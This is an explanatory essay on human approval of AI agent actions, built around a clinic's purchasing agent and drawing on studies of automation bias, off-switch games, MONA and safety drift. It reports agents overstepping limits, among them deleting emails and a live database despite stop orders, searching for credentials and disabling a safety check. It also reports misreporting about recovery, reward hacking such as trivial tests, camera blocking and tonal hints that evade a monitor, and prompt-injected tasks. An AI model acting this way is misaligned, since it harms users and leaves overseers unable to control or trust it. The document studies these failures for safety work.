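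Adding more people may not help if they decide by vote. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets in one condition where only 10 per cent of images contained a target. Combining several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error but not the misses in that condition, because the majority usually missed the target.

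The same thing would happen with approvers like Anthropic's testers. Suppose three of them judge each request independently and each refuses 13.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A majority vote would stop only about 5 per cent. If a single refusal were enough to block a request, they would stop about 35 per cent (1 − 0.864³), but they would also raise more false alarms and do three times the work of one approver. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because they would overlook many of the same commands.

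Every approval request is also a recommendation, since the agent has already judged the action to be good. People tend to accept advice from automated systems even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

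| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group lost almost half of its accuracy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, automation bias also grows as a recommendation becomes harder to check, and explaining the recommendation doesn't reliably reduce it. The clinic's manager can check a glove price in seconds, but she would need to make a phone call to find out whether Harlow Medical is a real company, so the bias is more likely to affect her decision about Harlow.

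People who use an agent can gradually get worse at judging whether to approve its actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to AI agents an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to intervene when she has to. For example, a manager who hasn't bought gloves herself for two years may no longer know what they should cost.

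Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, an agent could learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests, because tired people approve them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in a deployed product.

### When skimming makes sense

Some inattention is a reasonable choice. Suppose 1 in 5,000 of the clinic agent's requests is dangerous, and approving a dangerous one costs $2,000. Careful reading then saves at most $2,000 ÷ 5,000, or $0.40, per request on average. If reading a request takes a minute and the manager's time is worth $60 an hour, each one she reads costs $1, so she loses at least $0.60 on average.

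Reading faster might not change this. Hossain and colleagues' participants took 33 seconds with the fuller display, which would cost her $0.55, still more than she could save. They took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, which would cost her $0.27, but at that speed they approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

Reading becomes worthwhile if the possible loss is $200,000, perhaps because the request would expose every patient's records. It then saves up to $40 on average and still costs $1, so the manager would come out ahead even if she caught only one dangerous request in ten. But most of that loss might fall on the patients. If she would bear only $2,000 of it herself, her own reason to read is no stronger than before.

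| Loss if she approves a dangerous request | Most that reading saves everyone | Most that it saves the manager | What reading costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, all hers | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1 |
| $200,000, all hers | $40 | $40 | $1 |
| $200,000, of which $2,000 is hers | $40 | $0.40 | $1 |

In the last case she skims, although reading would make everyone together up to $39 better off per request. Telling her to be more careful doesn't change what she gains from reading. The clinic could make her responsible for more of the loss, pay her for time spent on approvals, or reward her for catching dangerous requests. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* gives some support for rewards. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than how much it was worth.

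The manager also doesn't know that the risk is 1 in 5,000. If nothing has gone wrong in 2,000 approved requests, she may conclude that there is no danger. But if 1 request in 670 were dangerous, she would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous ones in 2,000. At that rate, reading would save up to $3 per request if a dangerous one causes a $2,000 loss, and skimming would be a mistake. A clean record justifies less confidence than it seems to, especially after the agent gets new tools or a new model.

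The calculation may explain some of the approvals in Anthropic's experiment. The testers would lose nothing if a command damaged someone else's project, so many had little to gain by reading closely. Developers with their own code at stake have more reason to read, though they may still underestimate losses to customers.

### Asking at better moments

One way to make better use of people's attention is to ask them less often, and when their answer is most useful. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this for tasks with many steps in *When Should Users Check?* If an agent gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time, it has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting them all right. A user who checks only at the end may find that an error in step 2 has made every later step wrong, so the agent has to redo nine steps. If the user had checked after step 5, the agent would have had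 to redo four.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people deal with agents' errors. Most confirmed whether the result was right, searched the history for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the later steps. The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time between one check and the next:

time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

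The full model works backwards from the last step, adds the expected time for the rest of the task, and picks the checkpoints that minimize the total. The next check comes earlier when a step is error-prone and later when a series of steps is reliable.

They then tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the chosen points and 265 seconds with a check only at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. Most participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks. People spent more time confirming but less time searching for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was also 38 per cent quicker, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

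The benefit came almost entirely from early errors, where the checks saved about 29 per cent of the time. The checks saved about 2 per cent for errors in the middle of a task and made the task 4.5 per cent slower for late errors.

The time savings don't show that people would stop more dangerous actions. The model assumes that the agent can redo a step, but nobody can undo a payment to a fraudulent supplier or the leak of a patient list. It also assumes that people notice an error when they check. The experiment made errors easier to notice, because six of every seven tasks contained one and people who expect errors look harder. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should always stop before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

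The clinic could still apply the main result by asking the manager to approve the supplier and payment terms at the start, when they are easy to change, and asking her again just before the agent sends the money. She would not have to approve every form the agent fills in. This also fits the behavior of Claude Code users, who often reject plans but almost never reject single commands.

### Testing approvers with planted requests

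Nobody can tell how good an approver is from ordinary requests, because nobody knows which of the approved ones were dangerous. The clinic could test its manager by occasionally planting a request that she ought to refuse. Its software would record her answer and make sure the action never ran. Anthropic's experiment used this method once per person.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting requests as a regular check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly calls for AI companies to measure how reliably their human reviewers catch problems in what AI agents do.

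A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted requests. If the manager catches 18 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. If one request in every hundred is planted, she would have to answer 2,000 requests to see those 20. The planted requests also have to resemble real dangers. If they are all crude, such as a payment to an obviously fake company, she may learn to spot those and still approve a convincing forgery.

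Planting requests can also give her a reason to read. Suppose she must spend two hours retraining, worth $120 of her time, whenever she misses a planted request. If one request in a hundred is planted, reading each request saves her up to $1.20 in retraining and $0.40 in losses. The total is more than the $1 that reading costs her, so she no longer gains by skimming.

It is less certain that this would make her better at catching real dangers. One planted request in a hundred would make dangerous-looking requests about 50 times as common, but still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only one remedy, giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their performance,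 increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Any improvement may also fade quickly. When Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had just seen the agent fail visibly, they caught the hidden mistake in the next task 12 times out of 24. When a task without mistakes came in between, they caught it once out of 11. The second group is very small, but the result suggests that a planted request in the morning may do little to keep the manager attentive in the afternoon. Participants caught more hidden mistakes in the second half of the study, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed (51 per cent, up from 28), though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

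Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed plants to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that employers could misuse these tests, which are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their score instead of their judgement. A manager who worries about missing plants could also refuse everything unfamiliar, and the clinic would run out of gloves, so the clinic would have to count her false alarms too.

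These results affect how financial agents are classified under Hsu and colleagues' draft. For an agent to be classed as one whose material actions a person approves, the logs must show that people really review requests, taking time over them and sometimes editing or refusing them. If people accept requests by reflex, the draft assigns the agent to a more autonomous class, even though the software still stops and asks every time.

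## Will the AI ask, and can the approver understand the request?

The people in those experiments saw the requests they misjudged, but the clinic's manager can't refuse a payment that the agent makes without asking her. Even if the agent does ask, its request may leave out the fact that would have made her refuse.

### Rules in software and instructions to the model

The clinic has two ways to make its agent stop before paying a new supplier. The payment software can hold the money until the manager clicks "allow", or someone can write "ask before paying a new supplier" in the agent's instructions. When both methods work, the manager sees the same request, but the instruction works only if the model still has it, recognises that it applies and follows it.

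In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence work, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. According to her account, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software condenses an agent's history when it grows too long for the model. The condensed history left out her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails in bulk. She told it to stop three times between 6.01 and 6.03 pm, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

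The order to wait and the orders to stop were all messages to the model. If the software had given the agent read-only access to the inbox, losing a message would not have mattered. The trial run was also misleading, because its inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the failure.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes a similar failure in July 2025. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was an instruction, and it evidently didn't block the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company was adding limits in software, by automatically separating test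 databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. A language model can write a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause, so the agent's answer explains little.

Anthropic's internal incident log describes three cases in which an agent acted when it should have asked first. When one agent's login failed, it searched the computer's settings for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, and it tried again with the check turned off. A third agent, asked to cancel "my job", chose the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager. Each agent was trying to finish what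 the user had asked for, and treated a limit on its authority as a technical problem. The log shows that these failures happen, but not how often.

Firmer instructions do help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's request was harmless but vague, and a wrong guess could do damage. In one task, the user wants to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent may pick the wrong Alice Smith. Each model was tested with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention stopping, the second allowed the model to stop at any time, and the third required it to stop if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

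| Model | Stopped when told it could | Stopped when ordered to if unsure | Safety score (0 to 3), no mention of stopping | Safety score, ordered to stop if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Across all 12 models, the order raised the safety score by an average of 0.40, while permission to stop raised it by 0.17. The order hardly affected how helpful the agents were. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions overcome. The models are now old, and another language model did the scoring. The results still show that the effect of a written rule depends heavily on the model, since the smallest Llama model never stopped even when ordered to. GPT-5 seldom stopped but was fairly safe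 without being told to stop, so a low rate of stopping isn't always a bad sign.

Software can force the agent to ask for approval only when there is a recognisable trigger, such as a payment to a new payee. It can't enforce "ask if you aren't sure which Alice Smith the user means", so in cases like that the agent itself needs a reason to ask.

### When asking is worthwhile for the agent

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an ideal agent would have a reason to ask for approval. In their model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to her is U. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

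If the robot acts, it can expect the average value of U, written E[U]. Without asking, then, the best it can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. If it asks someone who allows every good action and stops every bad one, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The gain from asking is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's benefit from asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot benefits because it learns something about U from the human's answer. If she switched the robot off at random, waiting for her would have no such benefit.

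Suppose the clinic's agent thinks paying Harlow in advance is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20. Paying without asking is worth −5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks a manager who is always right, the payment goes ahead only in the good case, so asking is worth half of 10, or 5.

Now suppose she is wrong 30 per cent of the time, whether the payment is good or bad. She allows the good payment 70 per cent of the time, which adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5. She also allows the bad one 30 per cent of the time, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3. Asking is now worth only 0.5, which is still better than doing nothing. If she were wrong more than a third of the time, the agent would do better to do nothing.

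The result changes if the agent is more confident.

| What the agent believes about the payment | Act without asking | Do nothing | Ask a perfect approver | Ask an approver who is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of +10, 50% chance of −20 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 5.7 |

In the second row, the manager's wrong refusals lose more than her right ones save, so the agent does better by going ahead without her. This is true whenever she is wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time. An agent that is completely sure of U gains nothing from asking even a perfect approver. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a person is sometimes right. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

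Their own model of human error gives lower error rates here than a flat 30 per cent, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β at 10, she would wrongly refuse the good payment 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Asking would be worth about 2.5 in the first row instead of 0.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

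The more general version is needed because people approving an agent's commands make a different pattern of mistakes. Suppose the manager allows 97 per cent of harmless payments and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, the latter being the same rate as Anthropic's testers. In the second row, asking her is then worth 7.002 and acting is worth 7, so subtracting even a small amount for her time would make acting the better choice.

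The off-switch game supports building agents that remain uncertain about what people want, but it doesn't show that today's agents are built that way or that they weigh the value of asking before they act. It also takes the agent's probabilities as given. If the agent believes the second row but the first row is true, it pays Harlow without asking, and the payment is worth −5 on average. A software gate would have forced it to ask, and even the manager who is wrong 30 per cent of the time would have raised the average to 0.5. By the agent's own figures, the gate lowers the average by 1.3, from 7 to 5.7, but it protects against the agent's overconfidence.

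### When the agent knows more than the approver

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it suits the old version or the new one, but she can't tell. The four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs if the code runs:

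| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0 the average of +3 and −5 is negative, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average of −1 and +5 is positive, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

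The AI can do better by asking only about the new code and running the old code without asking, since the old code can at worst waste a little time. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other policy does as well. The user makes no mistakes and the AI shares her goal, yet the best policy sometimes bypasses her because her answer can't take account of a fact she doesn't have.

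If the AI said in its request which kind of code it had, she would allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI able to tell the person everything it has observed can leave the decision to them without any loss.

Partial remedies are less dependable. Better information or more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the person more, telling the AI less, or allowing a limited message makes the ideal AI ask less often. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a line to the approval box will give an agent more reason to ask. These proofs leave out human error and the time the person spends on requests, both of which would normally make asking less attractive.

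Firms have a similar problem with employees who know more than their bosses. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that real authority, unlike the formal right to decide, depends on who has the information. A superior who doesn't know enough to choose for herself often does best to accept an informed subordinate's recommendation, so the subordinate in effect makes the decision. They list overload and urgency among the things that increase subordinates' real authority.

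Suppose the manager has time to look into eight requests a day and accepts the agent's recommendation on the rest. If she gets ten requests, she really decides 80 per cent of them. If the agent sends her 40, she decides 20 per cent, even though she still has to approve every payment. Urgency has the same effect, for example if the gloves run out on Friday and checking Harlow's references would take until Monday. Aghion and Tirole also note that a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, which is much of the reason for having an agent.

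After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back. The decision about what to do next was his, but if he had believed the agent, he wouldn't have known that he could recover the data. He tried the recovery himself and it worked. He later told Nolan that he would challenge such claims in future.

More explanation from the agent doesn't necessarily solve this. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that their safety team at Google DeepMind found that evidence gathered by an AI helped people a lot when they checked facts in AI output. The team also found that adding the AI's reasoning and its confidence could make people trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

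Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about its automatic reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. The company leaves out the explanations because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also leaves out tool outputs, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the company tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With both left out, however, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent found the name of a job by looking it up or made it up.

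The clinic's manager needs some explanation, since a payment to an unknown firm makes no sense until she knows that the usual supplier has no gloves. But the approval screen could show the stock figure directly from the supplier's website and the payment details from the bank form. She could then form a view before reading the agent's case for Harlow.

### Agents that aim for approval

In the schemes described so far, approval interrupts an agent that is pursuing something else. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed making approval the basis for everything an agent does. In his proposal, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't need to rate every action, because Arthur predicts his ratings. When Arthur can't predict them, the action Hugh would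 rate most highly may be to ask him.

A chess program that aims to win will play a good move whether or not anyone understands it, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think is good. Since an action has to look good to both of them, the ability of the weaker one limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

Christiano thought this was worth accepting because failures would be mild. An AI given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who might correct it. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, and someone notices. Arthur would also help fix his own design if Hugh approved of that. As with an approval gate, Hugh can judge unforeseen situations when they arise.

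How Hugh rates actions makes a large difference. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. If Hugh instead always rated the detour 0.995, a collapse 0 and a safe crossing 1, Arthur would take the detour. The first kind of rating shows which action is best, but not that driving onto a collapsing bridge is far worse than taking an unnecessary detour. An approval gate that accepts only "allow" or "refuse" omits the same information, which matters if developers later train an agent on the answers.

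Whether failures are mild also depends on what kind of mistakes Hugh makes. Random errors from careless rating would make Arthur sloppy. But if Hugh consistently overrates certain actions because he doesn't understand them, an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find those actions.

Christiano replied that Arthur's thinking should be approval-directed as well. Arthur would carry out a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots. A critic answered that this moves Hugh's errors down a level without removing them, since he can misjudge a step of reasoning as easily as an action. Another suggestion in the same discussion was to keep Hugh more capable than the process that proposes actions. Hugh would start with a weak Arthur and get more AI help as Arthur improved.

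Even if Hugh is cleverer than Arthur, he may approve a bad request if Arthur has seen something he hasn't. Suppose Arthur has read a court judgment against Harlow Medical and leaves it out of the request. Hugh would approve the payment no matter how clever he was. Researchers call the task of giving the overseer access to what the agent knows "informed oversight", and the case for approval-directed agents assumes that somebody will solve it.

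### Training on approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turn part of this idea into a training method in *MONA*. The method addresses reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in training by doing something its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, as when an early action makes a later evaluation easier to pass.

Such schemes can earn reward because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes that credit by scoring each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight.

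Suppose an AI learns to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. An overseer gives thorough tests a score of 0.9 and suspiciously easy ones 0.8. The program then scores 0.6 if the tests were thorough and 1.0 if they were easy.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total used by ordinary training | Score MONA uses for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
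| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training teaches the AI to write easy tests, while MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. MONA works as long as easy tests look slightly worse to the overseer, even if the overseer doesn't realise they are a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and found the same pattern. The ordinary agent wrote correct but trivial tests and earned more reward in training. The agent trained with MONA earned less, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

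In their second experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent triggered almost no penalties, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hint at nationality through tone. For example, it wrote a more negative summary for an English applicant than for a Welsh one with identical finances. Someone approving those summaries one by one would have found nothing to object to. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's results got much worse, while the MONA agent's stayed about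 the same.

The third experiment used a simple grid world, where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. An agent trained with MONA didn't learn this. When the MONA agent's training took more future steps into account, it generally performed better but was also more likely to learn the trick.

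These results depend on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval for a summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The agent went back to signalling nationality. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks sensible beforehand, not how it turned out. At an approval gate, showing people what a command did in a trial run may help them judge it, but if developers used those judgements as training rewards, they could bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

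An overseer who predicts results well can cause the same problem. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan put an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo to Lindner, one of MONA's developers. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and a reader approves it because they foresee that the book will sell well, without realising that it will sell because it is effective propaganda. The reader would have had no reason to favour the paragraph if they had foreseen nothing, and would have rejected it if they had foreseen everything. Lindner agreed that the method can fail when the overseer foresees only part of the outcome, but thought an agent was unlikely to learn such a strategy. It seems more plausible at the clinic, where the manager can easily foresee that Harlow will save her money without seeing that it does so by forging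 certificates.

A later test in the same grid world shows how much the quality of approval matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares the original team's published results for a neural-network agent with new runs in which approval came from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval (best run) |
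|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is only slightly reassuring, because the agent in Heath's best run mostly failed at the task altogether. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has had little chance to learn to cheat with two. Longer training would show whether it learns to do the task properly or to cheat. Human approval is closer to the learned version than to the exact one, which the original team calculated from a policy already known to be good.

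MONA can also reduce performance when the reward was already correct. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have rewarded it. Filan was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner expected MONA to allow results well beyond the overseer's own, since he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of. Christiano's limit would then depend on what Hugh can recognise as good, including many ideas he could not have come up with himself.

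Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended trying better monitoring first. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar still presented MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer, for cases where the overseer couldn't detect the hack.

If the clinic's agent had learned this way, its training would have given it no reason to make a request in March to get a worse one approved in June. The method doesn't guarantee that steps that each looked sensible add up to a sensible whole, and it doesn't address hacks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approver, for example by making a person think that an action will turn out well. An agent rewarded for the manager's approval of each request could still learn to write the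 request about Harlow so that she says yes.

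## How can actions that were each approved add up to harm?

Suppose the clinic's agent always asks before it acts and describes each request accurately, and the manager answers each one sensibly. The agent asks to export the patient list to a folder called "Spring mailing" so staff can print address labels. She agrees because the folder is on the clinic's own system. A week later, the agent asks to share that folder with Harlow Medical, which needs the delivery calendar stored there, and she agrees because a delivery calendar is harmless. Harlow now has every patient's name and address, although the agent never asked the manager whether to send them.

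Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this pattern safety drift and define it formally. They describe an agent's trajectory as

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is what the agent observes afterwards. Safety drift occurs when

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every step t,

but τ as a whole breaks a safety requirement. The vertical bar means "given", so each action is safe given its immediate context. At the clinic there are two actions, and the requirement is that patient data stays inside.

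Checking each action on its own can't detect this, however skilled or attentive the approver is. Suppose another clinic is identical except that nobody exported the patient list, and its manager receives the same request to share the folder. Nothing in the request shows whether the list was exported earlier, so a check that looks only at the request has to give the same answer at both clinics. Approval would leak the first clinic's patient list, and refusal would stop the second from sending its supplier a calendar.

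The definition leaves open how much counts as context. A manager who remembered the export would refuse to share the folder, and the request would no longer be safe given its context. But considering more of the earlier actions doesn't automatically help. Dhodapkar and Pishori had a small language model, Claude Haiku, judge agents' actions one at a time in simulated office and programming tasks. It flagged 20 of the 38 trajectories that contained a violation, probably because some actions, such as sending an email outside the company, look risky whatever came before. It also flagged 13 of the 34 that contained none. When the model could also see the three most recent actions, it flagged 22 of the trajectories with a violation and 16 of those without. It flagged more in both groups and was no better at telling them apart.

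### Four ways harm builds up

The leak through the shared folder happened because the actions combined, each supplying part of what the harm required. The order doesn't matter, since the agent could have shared an empty folder with Harlow and exported the list into it a month later. If the manager approves 50 actions in a week, she can read every request, but she can't think through all 1,225 pairs they form, let alone the 19,600 groups of three.

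Dhodapkar and Pishori give a similar office example. Someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves its findings in a working file and sends the result through an outside email service. The message contains the raw customer data as well as the summary. An approver who opened the attachment would have caught this at the last step, so showing approvers the full contents of a request can prevent some harmful combinations. It wouldn't have helped with the clinic's folder if the approval screen listed only the calendar.

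Harm can also accumulate when an agent repeats one harmless action. Suppose the clinic's owner lets the manager approve orders of up to $1,000 and wants to see anything larger. Over a year, the manager approves forty orders of gloves at $900 each, all at a good discount. The clinic has spent $36,000, and the owner has not received any requests for approval. This can happen even if nobody is trying to evade the limit.

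A manager who looked at the full history would find no single order that she clearly should have refused. The 34th order was no worse than the first, since it had the same supplier, price and quantity. If the clinic had $30,000 to spend, software could block the 34th order for exceeding that limit, but by then the clinic would already have bought $29,700 worth of gloves.

A series of actions can also use up the clinic's options. Suppose Harlow offers free software for managing stock, and the agent proposes moving to it in stages.

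| What the manager approves | What it would take to go back |
|---|---|
| Copy the stock records into Harlow's software | Delete the copy |
| Have staff enter new orders only there | Re-enter several weeks of orders by hand |
| Cancel the old software, which costs $80 a month | Buy it again and import everything |
| Delete the old backups, which nobody uses | Nothing would bring them back |

Each approval creates the reason for the next one. Once staff have stopped using the old software, paying $80 a month for it is a waste. Each request describes an immediate benefit, but the loss matters only if something goes wrong later, such as Harlow starting to charge for its software. By then the manager may see the problem clearly but have no affordable way to correct it.

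Dhodapkar and Pishori looked for a related pattern, which they call points of no return. They used 357 trajectories from an agent based on Claude Sonnet, working on 40 simulated tasks, to estimate how likely the agent was to commit a violation within the next five steps. In research and correspondence tasks, the chance was 85 per cent once the agent had reached even a "mild" level of risk, for instance by reading sensitive data. In system administration and debugging tasks, it stayed below 5 per cent at every level of risk.

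These points of no return are predictions about what the agent will probably do, and someone could still have stopped it. The figure for correspondence may also be too high, because the researchers labelled most steps by the tool the agent used and the sensitivity of the data. An agent that read a sensitive file, removed the private parts and emailed the rest could count as having leaked the file.

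The remaining way that approved actions can add up to harm is through division of the work. The manager approved both steps that exposed the patient list, so she could in principle have connected them. When several people or agents share the work, there may be nobody who knows about both steps. In Isaac Asimov's 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, robots can't knowingly harm a human being, but the detective Elijah Baley works out that a murderer could still use them to kill someone. One robot puts poison in a drink that it doesn't expect anyone to swallow, and another robot, which knows nothing about the poison, serves it.

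At the clinic, the receptionist might let one agent send a reminder service a list of appointments, identified only by patient number and type of treatment. The bookkeeper might let another agent send a billing company a list matching those numbers to names. If the two companies have the same owner, the owner can combine the lists to work out who is receiving which treatment. Each employee checked their own list and correctly concluded that it didn't reveal this.

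### How often agents cause harm this way

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as coding agents on 716 tasks, for 9,308 runs in total. Each run took place in an isolated copy of a software project, where the agent's commands really changed files, databases and permissions. In 289 tasks, the project's files or tool outputs contained malicious instructions. Another 186 had no attacker but offered the agent a risky shortcut. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a note in a configuration file, showed that a reasonable-sounding request was unsafe to carry out directly.

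The researchers recorded every command and its effects. They used fixed rules to search this record for harmful patterns, and a language model to look for harm the rules missed. A run counted as "compositional harm" if either a rule or the language model flagged harm from a sequence of actions that each looked harmless. One rule, for example, looked for an agent that read private data and then sent it elsewhere. The rates are based on the 8,146 runs that remained after excluding those in which the agent did nothing useful or refused when there was a safe way to do the task.

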